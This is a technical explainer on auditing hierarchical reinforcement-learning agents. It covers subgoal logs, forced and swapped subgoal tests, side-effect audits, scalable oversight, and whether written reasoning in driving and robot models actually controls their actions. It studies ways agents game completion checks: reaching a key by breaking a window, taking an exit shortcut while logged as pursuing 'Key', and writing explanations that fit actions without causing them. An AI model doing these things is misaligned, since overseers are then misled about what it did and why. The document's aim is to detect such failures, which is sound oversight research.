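Suppose the designer logs 1,000 episodes from the usual starting state and counts which subgoal follows which. The numbers here are invented.

| Previous subgoal | Next: Key | Next: Door | Next: Treasure | Next: Exit | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Key | 0 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 486 | 0 | 324 |
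| Treasure | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 486 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent chose Key 900 times and reached it 810 times, a success rate of 90%. It opened the door in only 60% of its 810 attempts, so Door is the skill that most needs practice. With the door open, it reached the treasure in 437 of 486 attempts, or 90%. If the designer also counted the 100 attempts at the start, when the treasure was out of reach, Treasure's success rate would drop to 75%, and a bad choice by the high-level policy would look like a failure of the low-level policy. The designer should therefore calculate success rates separately for states in which the agent has what it needs.

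These rates also show that the exits were mistakes or random choices, because an agent with these skills can expect 1.33 from the long plan and 0.90 from Exit.

A success rate is imprecise when it comes from few attempts. The standard error of Door's 60% is under two percentage points with 810 attempts, but would be 11 points with 20. The log also covers only situations in which the policy chose the subgoal, so the log of an agent that always chooses to exit doesn't show how well it can open doors.

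The value gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest value estimates at a decision. For an agent with correct values and perfect skills, it is 0.71 at the start. If each subgoal succeeds only 70% of the time, the gap falls to 0.03, with Key just ahead of Exit, and a small error in the estimates could reverse the choice. However, a large gap doesn't mean the choice is right. If an agent has only ever chosen Exit and its other estimates are still at zero, its gap is 0.90, which is larger than the 0.71 for the agent with correct values.

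The designer can follow training by calculating the same summaries for successive blocks of episodes. The long plan becomes better than Exit when the success rates rise above about 69%. If the rates pass that point but the share of episodes that begin with Exit doesn't fall soon afterwards, the high-level policy has probably not adjusted to the low level's improvement. These comparisons are valid only if the completion tests stay the same throughout.

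### An order that depends on the starting position

Comparing traces from different starting states can show more than reading a single trace. In Coffee and Mail, one of Han and colleagues' test tasks, an agent on a grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching an office after collecting both coffee and mail. The trained agent collected the coffee first from one starting position and the mail first from another, taking the shorter route to the office each time.

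Some earlier methods represent such a task as a diagram of the permitted orders. The diagram includes both orders but doesn't show which one the agent will take from a given position. The two traces show this, and they also show that the policy hadn't memorised a single order, although they cover only two starting positions. This agent chooses its subgoal again at every time step, so a readable trace has to merge repeated choices.

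Han and colleagues also generate an explanation while the agent is running. It gives the subgoals completed so far, the current subgoal and a forecast of what comes next. The forecast comes from a tree rather than from the policy. During training, the program stores every sequence of completed subgoals in this tree, along with the rewards. It then searches the tree for the shortest continuation that earned a reward.

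This works in Coffee and Mail, which has only one reward, but it could mislead in the key-and-treasure task. Suppose the agent once fetched the key and then left by the exit during training. The shortest rewarded continuation after Key is then Exit, which is one subgoal, rather than Door and Treasure, which are two. The forecast would be that the agent was about to leave, when it was actually following its policy towards the treasure. Running the trained policy in a simulator and recording its choices would give a better forecast.

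### Plans that people can read in advance

A symbolic planner finds the whole sequence of subgoals before the agent acts, using a written description of what each subgoal requires and changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and groups 20 of them under hierarchical policies. Of those 20, 12 focus on making the policy interpretable, and three of the 12 combine a planner with learned low-level policies.

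*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) applies this arrangement to a simulated robot arm that moves blocks. The subgoals have names such as "Put X in Bin". The system checks yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the arm is holding a block, to tell whether it has reached a subgoal. A person can read the plan and add or reorder subgoals before the arm moves. The system completed 90% to 100% of trials on eight tasks, while a single-level agent with the same kind of goals completed 0% to 80%.

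That agent scored its 80% on a task that required moving two blocks apart, which it did partly by knocking one off the table. A log that recorded only "blocks apart, reached" would not distinguish this from a careful move, so success labels still need to be checked against the behaviour.

The planner's advantage is that its reasons are explicit. Door comes after Key because the written description lists the key as a requirement for the door. A learned policy's log contains only a higher number for Key. However, someone has to write that description correctly, whereas a learned policy can discover the order from reward. Prakash and colleagues left studies with human participants for future work.

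### Finding which level failed

Park and Kwon used subgoals to sort the failures of their language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. They attributed 2 of the 54 failed episodes on familiar kinds of task (3.7%) to bad subgoals, and 4 of the 68 on unfamiliar kinds (5.9%). They concluded that most failures came from errors in carrying out the subgoals, which supported their decision to keep training the low level and leave the high level fixed.

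With numbers this small, the true shares could be as high as about 13% and 14%. Park and Kwon also don't explain who judged the failures or by what criteria, which matters because a poor free-text subgoal can be hard to tell from a reasonable one that went wrong.

A written list makes it possible to divide failures between the high and low levels more mechanically. In the invented log above, 563 of the 1,000 episodes ended without the treasure. The agent left by the exit in 100 of them and failed at a subgoal it could have reached in the other 463, so the low level accounts for 82% of the failures.

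Even this count depends on what the designer expects of the high-level policy. If each subgoal succeeds only 60% of the time, an agent that goes for the treasure will usually fail at Key, Door or Treasure, and each failure will appear in the log as a low-level failure. But Exit would have been the better choice from the start, so the high-level policy was also at fault.

### Studies with people

There is little evidence on whether subgoal traces help people understand an agent. The closest studies tested related kinds of explanation, and none gave participants logs from an agent that had learned to choose from a fixed set of subgoals.

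The largest study is by Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 120 people to play a game in which a chef has to deliver several meals on time. They excluded 15 who made no effort to play and split the other 105 into seven equal groups. Six groups received advice from a planner. Some saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Others also saw its subgoal, such as the salad, or a list of every meal the action could help make. In three of these six groups, about 15% of the advice was deliberately bad.

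Those three groups followed good advice at similarly high rates. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two games. Everyone then played a final game without advice. Participants who had seen subgoals earlier, with either reliable or unreliable advice, delivered meals with significantly less delay than those who had received unreliable advice with no explanation. In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short clips and preferred the subgoal explanations to both alternatives.

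The study's design probably favoured subgoal labels. Das and colleagues created bad advice by replacing the right action with one for a different meal, so the label would often have named the wrong meal. A label would help less if the advisor picked the right meal but a slow way of preparing it. The participants were also novices who played for about 40 minutes.

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a task much closer to key-and-treasure. A flat agent learned to fetch a key, go through a door and reach a goal on a grid. To extract subgoals, the researchers then made the agent take some random actions and measured how often its later route still passed through each state. The method identified getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal as subgoals, much the same list a person would write.

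In one experiment, 60 people saw the agent's whole path, its subgoals or randomly chosen steps, and rated them from 1 to 5. Subgoals scored higher than random steps on every question, and people found them more succinct than the whole path. But subgoals scored only 3.38 as a way to predict the agent's route. In a second experiment, explanations based on subgoals scored above 4 for making clear why the agent took its next action. Participants' overall ratings correlated much more strongly with whether they felt able to predict the route (0.74) than with succinctness (0.08). These ratings are opinions about the explanations, and the experiment didn't measure whether people's predictions were correct.

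*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations helped people predict what a robot would do in group conversations. The robot had learned from example conversations, not from reward. One type of explanation broke its choice into stages, such as whether to address one person or the group, and another treated the choice as a single step. Twenty people made 80 side-by-side judgements in total, preferring the staged explanation 45 times and the single-step one 23 times. But neither type helped them predict the robot's behaviour better than no explanation did, and their satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly.

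People may therefore like explanations that divide behaviour into stages even if those explanations don't help them understand the agent. To test this directly for subgoal traces, researchers could plant a known fault in an agent, such as a low-level policy that often fails to open doors. They would give some participants the agent's logs and others only video of its behaviour, then compare how often each group found the fault.

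## Testing whether the trace matches the behaviour

A trace row that reads "Key, 20 steps, reached" can be accurate and still mislead. The low-level policy may have passed over the key on a route it takes whatever its subgoal is, or it may have reached the key by breaking a window. The row also doesn't show why the high-level policy chose Key, because that policy is usually a neural network that only scores one subgoal higher than the others. To find out whether a trace is faithful, the designer has to change something and watch what the agent does.

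### Forcing a subgoal

The designer can override the high-level policy, give the low-level policy a subgoal and count how often the agent meets that subgoal's condition. The trials should start from many places, because the low-level policy can follow a subgoal in one part of the building but not in another.

Suppose an agent told to fetch the key gets it in 95 of 100 trials that start far from the exit, but in only 40 of 100 that start near it. Every trial starts 20 steps from the key, so distance to the key doesn't explain the difference, and the gap of 55 percentage points is about ten times the standard error. If the designer pooled the trials, the success rate would be 67.5%, and the agent would seem to need only more practice at fetching the key.

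The next check is how the other 60 trials near the exit ended. If most timed out, the low-level policy may have had little practice at fetching the key from there. But if the agent walked out of the exit in 55 of them, the log for each would read "Key, 5 steps, episode over", with a reward of 1. A reader who counted only the chosen subgoals would conclude that the agent was trying for the treasure, when it was actually taking the shortcut with "Key" logged as its subgoal.

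The agent could learn this if the low-level policy earns some of the task's reward. Suppose it gets 0.5 for reaching its current subgoal plus half of any task reward, and its return stops when the subgoal ends. Before discounting, the key and the exit are both worth 0.5, so the policy does best by going to whichever is closer. With the key 20 steps away and the exit 5, the key is worth 0.41 at γ = 0.99 and the exit 0.48. If the exit is 40 steps away instead, its value falls to 0.33, and the policy fetches the key. A perfectly trained policy would never fetch the key when the exit is 5 steps away, but the two values are close enough there for learning errors to decide many trials. To confirm the cause, the designer can retrain the low-level policy on the subgoal reward alone and repeat the test.

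A lower level rewarded only for its subgoal can harm the overall task. For this reason, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, rewarded both levels of a chatbot for qualities such as low toxicity. The upper level shaped each reply as a whole, and the lower level picked the words. Stanford's course lecture *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* gives the opposite advice, which is to train the lower level to accomplish the subgoal, "not the original task". It also warns that training both levels end to end with learned subgoals produces a flat policy.

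A compromise is to share the task's reward with the low-level policy but make the subgoal bonus large enough to outweigh it. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) uses a bonus of at least twice the maximum number of steps in an episode, for tasks with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. With three subgoals of up to 25 steps each, that is at least 150. The bonus is this large because the proof has to cover the worst case. In the example above, a bonus of about 1.21 would be enough to make a key 20 steps away the better choice, even if the low-level policy were one step from the exit and received all of the exit's reward.

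### Swapping subgoals

An agent can have a high success rate even if the subgoal doesn't control its behaviour. If it gets the key in 95 of 100 trials when the subgoal is Key, but also in 90 of 100 when the subgoal is Exit, it is mostly fetching the key regardless of the subgoal. A swap test can detect this. The designer lets the agent walk towards the key for five steps, then changes the subgoal to Exit and keeps everything else the same. If the subgoal controls the low-level policy, the agent should turn towards the exit. The two subgoals must be achievable and require different movements, since swapping overlapping subgoals may change nothing even in an agent that follows them.

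In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of them behaved similarly on real robots. However, a simple classifier could accurately identify the new target from the networks' internal activity. Finding the current subgoal encoded in a low-level network is therefore poor evidence that the subgoal controls the actions.

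A likely cause is the training data. *CAST* (2025) explains that a policy can ignore its instruction and still do well in training if the scene alone predicts the right action. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In one set of tasks, where each scene was usually paired with one target object, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced a policy's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9%. In another set, where several tasks share a scene, the same change reduced that policy's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%.

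A two-level agent could develop the same habit. Once the high-level policy almost always picks Key at the start, the low-level policy is rarely trained in that state with any other subgoal, so further training does nothing to make its actions there depend on the label. Training with randomly chosen subgoals, as in h-DQN's first phase, avoids this, which is another reason to train the low-level policy first and then freeze it.

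The designer can also include trials with no valid subgoal. The benchmark *InstructMove* (2026) tested one of the same robot policies in 100 fixed scenes and found that it could switch to a newly named object, but often grasped something even when the instruction named no valid target. The designer can run an equivalent test on the key-and-treasure agent by giving the low-level policy a label it has never seen. If the policy still heads for the key, some of its successes under the label Key would have happened without that label.

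### Auditing how the agent reached the subgoal

Klissarov and colleagues describe feudal methods as ones in which each level sets a goal for the level below without specifying how to reach it. The completion test for the Key subgoal therefore passes whether the agent walked round to the key or broke a window to reach it.

To audit side effects, a program can compare the whole state before and after each attempt and set aside the changes that the subgoal requires. A reviewer then sorts the rest into harmless and unwanted changes. The program also has to record events during the attempt, because a collision with a person may not change the final state. The audit should report results separately for each subgoal, so that the designer knows which skill to retrain.

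Rare side effects take many attempts to find. If the agent breaks something in 2% of attempts, there is a 13% chance that 100 attempts will show no damage. As a rule of thumb, n attempts without an incident rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the true rate could still be 3% after 100 attempts without damage.

Once the designer knows about a side effect, a penalty can discourage it, but the penalty has to go to the right level. Suppose breaking the window at step 6 shortens the walk to the key from 20 steps to 12. If the task's reward includes a penalty of 1 for breaking the window and only the high-level policy receives that reward, the long plan is still worth 2.02, far more than Exit. The high-level policy keeps choosing Key, and the low-level policy keeps breaking the window because the shorter route earns it more reward. A much smaller penalty works if the low-level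 policy receives it. The shorter route is worth 0.886 to that policy and the longer one 0.818, so a penalty of 0.1 at step 6 is enough to make it take the longer route.

#### Separate rewards for what and how

Qian and colleagues build this division into the rewards. Their high-level reward depends on the state, the new subtask and the previous one, so it can encode preferences about the order of subtasks. Their low-level reward depends on the state, the primitive action and the current subtask, so it can encode preferences about how to carry out that subtask. Both are added to the usual rewards for the task and for completing subtasks.

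They prove that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the state and the primitive action, can't express some of these preferences. In one of their tasks, an agent in a simulated kitchen carries apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between the two and keep away from a stool when it is on its way to pick up or drop an egg. If the state doesn't include the agent's current subtask, an ordinary reward can't depend on whether an empty-handed agent near the stool is heading for an egg or an apple.

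The system uses a language model to turn written preferences into code for the two rewards. The model writes several candidates, and a program discards those with errors. The system trains low-level policies first and keeps those that complete their subtasks often enough. It then trains high-level policies on top of them and keeps the pairs that do well enough at the task. In the comparison method, the language model writes a single ordinary reward from the same preferences.

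In the apples-and-eggs task, 62.5% of the two-level rewards that let the agent complete the task led to the best possible behaviour on all counts, and none of the ordinary ones did. In a simulated rescue task, the corresponding shares were 69.2% and 12.5%. These percentages are rough because each method had at most 24 candidates per task. Participants who watched videos of the rescue task gave agents with two-level rewards 4.76 out of 5 for following the preferred order, and agents with ordinary rewards 2.42. Both groups of agents got similar ratings for avoiding hazards while carrying supplies, probably because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying something.

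These rewards cover only the side effects that someone thought to mention. If nobody wrote down a preference about windows, the agent may still break them, so the audit is still necessary.

Telling a trained robot how to do a task is not yet a dependable alternative. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran robot policies' failed attempts with a different random seed, a written correction, or the opposite correction. Across 390 failures by three general-purpose models, retrying with a new seed succeeded 28.2% of the time, the correction 12.8% and the opposite correction 11.8%. After training on instructions that described each stage of the movement, the robots moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, but they didn't consistently succeed more often.

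### Changing one feature of the state

To learn why the high-level policy chose Key, the designer can change one feature of the state and see whether the choice changes. If the designer removes the treasure from the building, fetching the key and then leaving is worth 0.74, while leaving at once is worth 0.90, so the policy should switch to Exit. If it still chooses Key, the treasure is not the reason for its choice. It may have learned to start with Key in every building, which works well if every building in training had a treasure.

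The value estimates can reveal that the policy depends on a feature even when the trace stays the same, for example if changing the feature reduces Key's lead over the next-best subgoal from 0.71 to 0.10. Some of the changes should be irrelevant to the task, such as a different wall colour. A policy whose choices depend on wall colour has learned a coincidence from its training.

This test can miss a dependence if two features carry the same information. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever the door is open. A network that relies on the lamp won't respond if the designer changes only the door, so the designer should change such features together as well as separately. Edits can also create situations that never occur, such as a key that is both in the agent's hand and on the floor, and the network's response to those is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

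Even a clear result shows only what the choice depends on, not how the network uses that information. If removing the treasure changes the choice, the policy might be comparing the values of two plans, or it might have learned a simple rule to choose Key whenever there is treasure. Moving the treasure further away would help distinguish these, because only a policy that compares values should stop choosing Key once the treasure is far enough away.

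The same kind of test works on driving models, several of which write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the camera images to remove objects that a model had named as a reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always follow that reasoning, and in some cases it stayed about the same. In a two-level agent, the equivalent would be a high-level policy that switches from Key to Exit while the low-level policy carries on towards the key. The designer therefore needs to check the movement as well as the recorded choice.

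### Robot models that write their reasoning before acting

Written reasoning, like a subgoal trace, is a readable record that comes before the action, and people are tempted to read both as explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness for such records.

Reasoning is mechanistically faithful if it causes the action. For example, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a self-driving car's reasoning, the car must plan a right turn, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by bypassing the reasoning. Testing this requires interventions. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker, requiring only that the written steps fit the scene, one another and the action, so it can be judged from recordings alone.

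Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. They check five things:

- the description matches the camera image;
- the justification follows from the description;
- the manoeuvre follows from the justification;
- the path carries out the manoeuvre;
- the path also fits the justification.

A record counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. If the checks were perfect, a mechanistically faithful model would provably always pass. But passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because it could choose its path in some other way and still write a trace that matches it.

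The first comparison tested two versions of Alpamayo, an existing driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had extra reinforcement learning training. Its paths were often better even where an annotator judged its reasoning to be unchanged or worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better reasoning.

They then trained a driving model to be more consistent. Google's Gemini labelled a large set of examples, after a trial in which it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. A smaller model, Pinocchio, learned from those labels and reached a balanced accuracy of 87%. It then supplied part of the reward while the driving model trained on about 100,000 scenes. The table gives results for about 20,000 new scenes. Path error is the average distance from a human expert's path, so lower is better.

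| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The gain in consistency is large, with little loss of accuracy. But Gemini produced both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what Gemini scores as consistent. A more basic problem is that a model rewarded for passing consistency checks can improve by writing explanations that better fit its actions, so passing becomes weaker evidence that the reasoning causes the action.

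Foutter and colleagues also tested 66 scenes to which they had added a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for the newer Alpamayo-1.5. These counts are too small to show that consistency training makes a model safer. All the tests compared planned paths, and none of the models drove.

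#### What happens when someone edits the reasoning

Manalu and colleagues edited the written reasoning of four driving models to test whether it affected the models' paths. They measured how far each path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the paths produced without edits ended on the side, left or right, stated in the reasoning.

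Two of the models show that a trace can describe an action well without controlling it, or influence an action without describing it well. AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes. On those same test scenes, reversing the decision in its text moved its path less than 1% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved it 19% as much. It seems to need some text but to be little affected by the meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19% when the stated decision changed. But it went the way it had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of those mismatches may be small swerves on curving roads, since the test looked only at where the path ended.

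Two experiments on the robot policy DeepThinkVLA produced results that seem to conflict. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed parts of the policy's written reasoning, for example changing "grasp" to "release", and found no consistent movement in the intended direction. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the policy a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the text it writes for the correct one. In tasks where only the language specifies the goal, this restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The results probably differ because the policy in the second experiment could get the correct goal only from the written reasoning. It doesn't need that reasoning when the image or the instruction already makes the goal clear.

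### Where a subgoal label is in a stronger position

If that explanation is right, a low-level policy whose only instruction is its subgoal should follow it more closely than a driving model follows its own text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also found that written reasoning has a strong causal effect on an action when it is part of the process that generates that action. The low-level policy in the key-and-treasure task never sees a description of the whole task. If it learned from random subgoals and a separate reward for each, the subgoal label is its only information about where to go. Park and colleagues note that low-level robot policies trained on a fixed set of commands do follow them.

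A fixed list of subgoals also makes the tests easier. The designer can swap Key for Exit by changing one input, and the completion test then determines whether the agent reached the new subgoal. This requires no paraphrases and no language model to judge the result.

The advantage disappears if the low-level policy can choose the right actions without the label. This can happen if the low-level policy receives the task's reward, if the high-level policy makes the subgoal predictable from the state, or if the designer treats subgoals only as advice. Even when the label is the only instruction, it doesn't prevent side effects or explain the high-level policy's choice. A low-level policy that follows Key perfectly may still break the window, and the high-level policy may have picked Key because of the wall colour.

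### Feedback on short segments

A person reviewing an agent's behaviour may be able to judge a 20-step walk to the key but not a whole episode of several thousand steps. In Yan and Lipton's mathematical model of this limit, an episode has up to Hₕ subgoals of Hₗ steps each, and a person can reliably judge at most Hₕ or Hₗ items in a row, whichever is larger. With three subgoals of up to 25 steps each, the person can judge 25 steps at a time instead of 75.

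If people can score each segment with a number, feedback on the low level is enough. The scores for the subgoals add up to a score for the whole plan, and the losses from imperfect skills also add up instead of multiplying. The algorithm gives the low-level policy the large bonus described earlier so that each segment ends where the next one should begin. With a standard learning method at the low level, the average loss per episode over K episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

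If people can only say which of two segments is better, low-level feedback may not be enough. Comparisons between different walks to the key don't show whether fetching the key is better than leaving. Someone also has to compare sequences of subgoals, and the answer depends on the agent's skills, because the long plan is better than Exit only if the agent can carry it out reliably enough.

Yan and Lipton consider two kinds of high-level feedback. In the first, reviewers judge plans by the agent's current skills, which they have to keep track of as it learns. In the second, they imagine that the agent carries out each plan perfectly, which is easier but introduces a bias. Halving the part of the error that comes from the low level takes four times as many low-level comparisons with the first kind and 16 times as many with the second.

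The theory assumes that some policy can reach every subgoal with certainty, and that the designer has chosen useful subgoals. It also doesn't cover harm that is visible only when segments are viewed together. For example, a reviewer may approve the walk to the key and the opening of the door without noticing that the agent left a fire exit blocked in between.

#### When the plan is right but the work is wrong

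Checking that an agent followed its plan doesn't show that it carried out each step correctly. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use AI agents for research tasks, some of which run for more than 19 hours. One had confirmed that the agent followed the intended plan but later found an implementation error that had affected the result. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third described an experiment that a single wrong if-statement had invalidated.

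These agents use language models and choose their own steps, and the interviews don't show how often such errors occur. But a subgoal trace has the same weakness, because it records the plan and leaves out most of the actions taken to carry it out.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that partly addresses this problem for language-model agents. For each requirement of a task, the method records whether the agent acts as though it has met the requirement and, separately, whether the execution record contains evidence that it has. It also keeps evidence from the environment separate from the agent's own statements. It flags an agent that moves on to the next step without any evidence that it completed the last one. The method doesn't judge whether the final answer is correct.

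With a fixed list of subgoals, the completion test provides this evidence automatically, but a faulty test can make it misleading. If the test for Door checks the wrong door, forced trials may show a 95% success rate for a skill the agent doesn't have. The designer should therefore watch some complete attempts at each subgoal, including those logged as successful.
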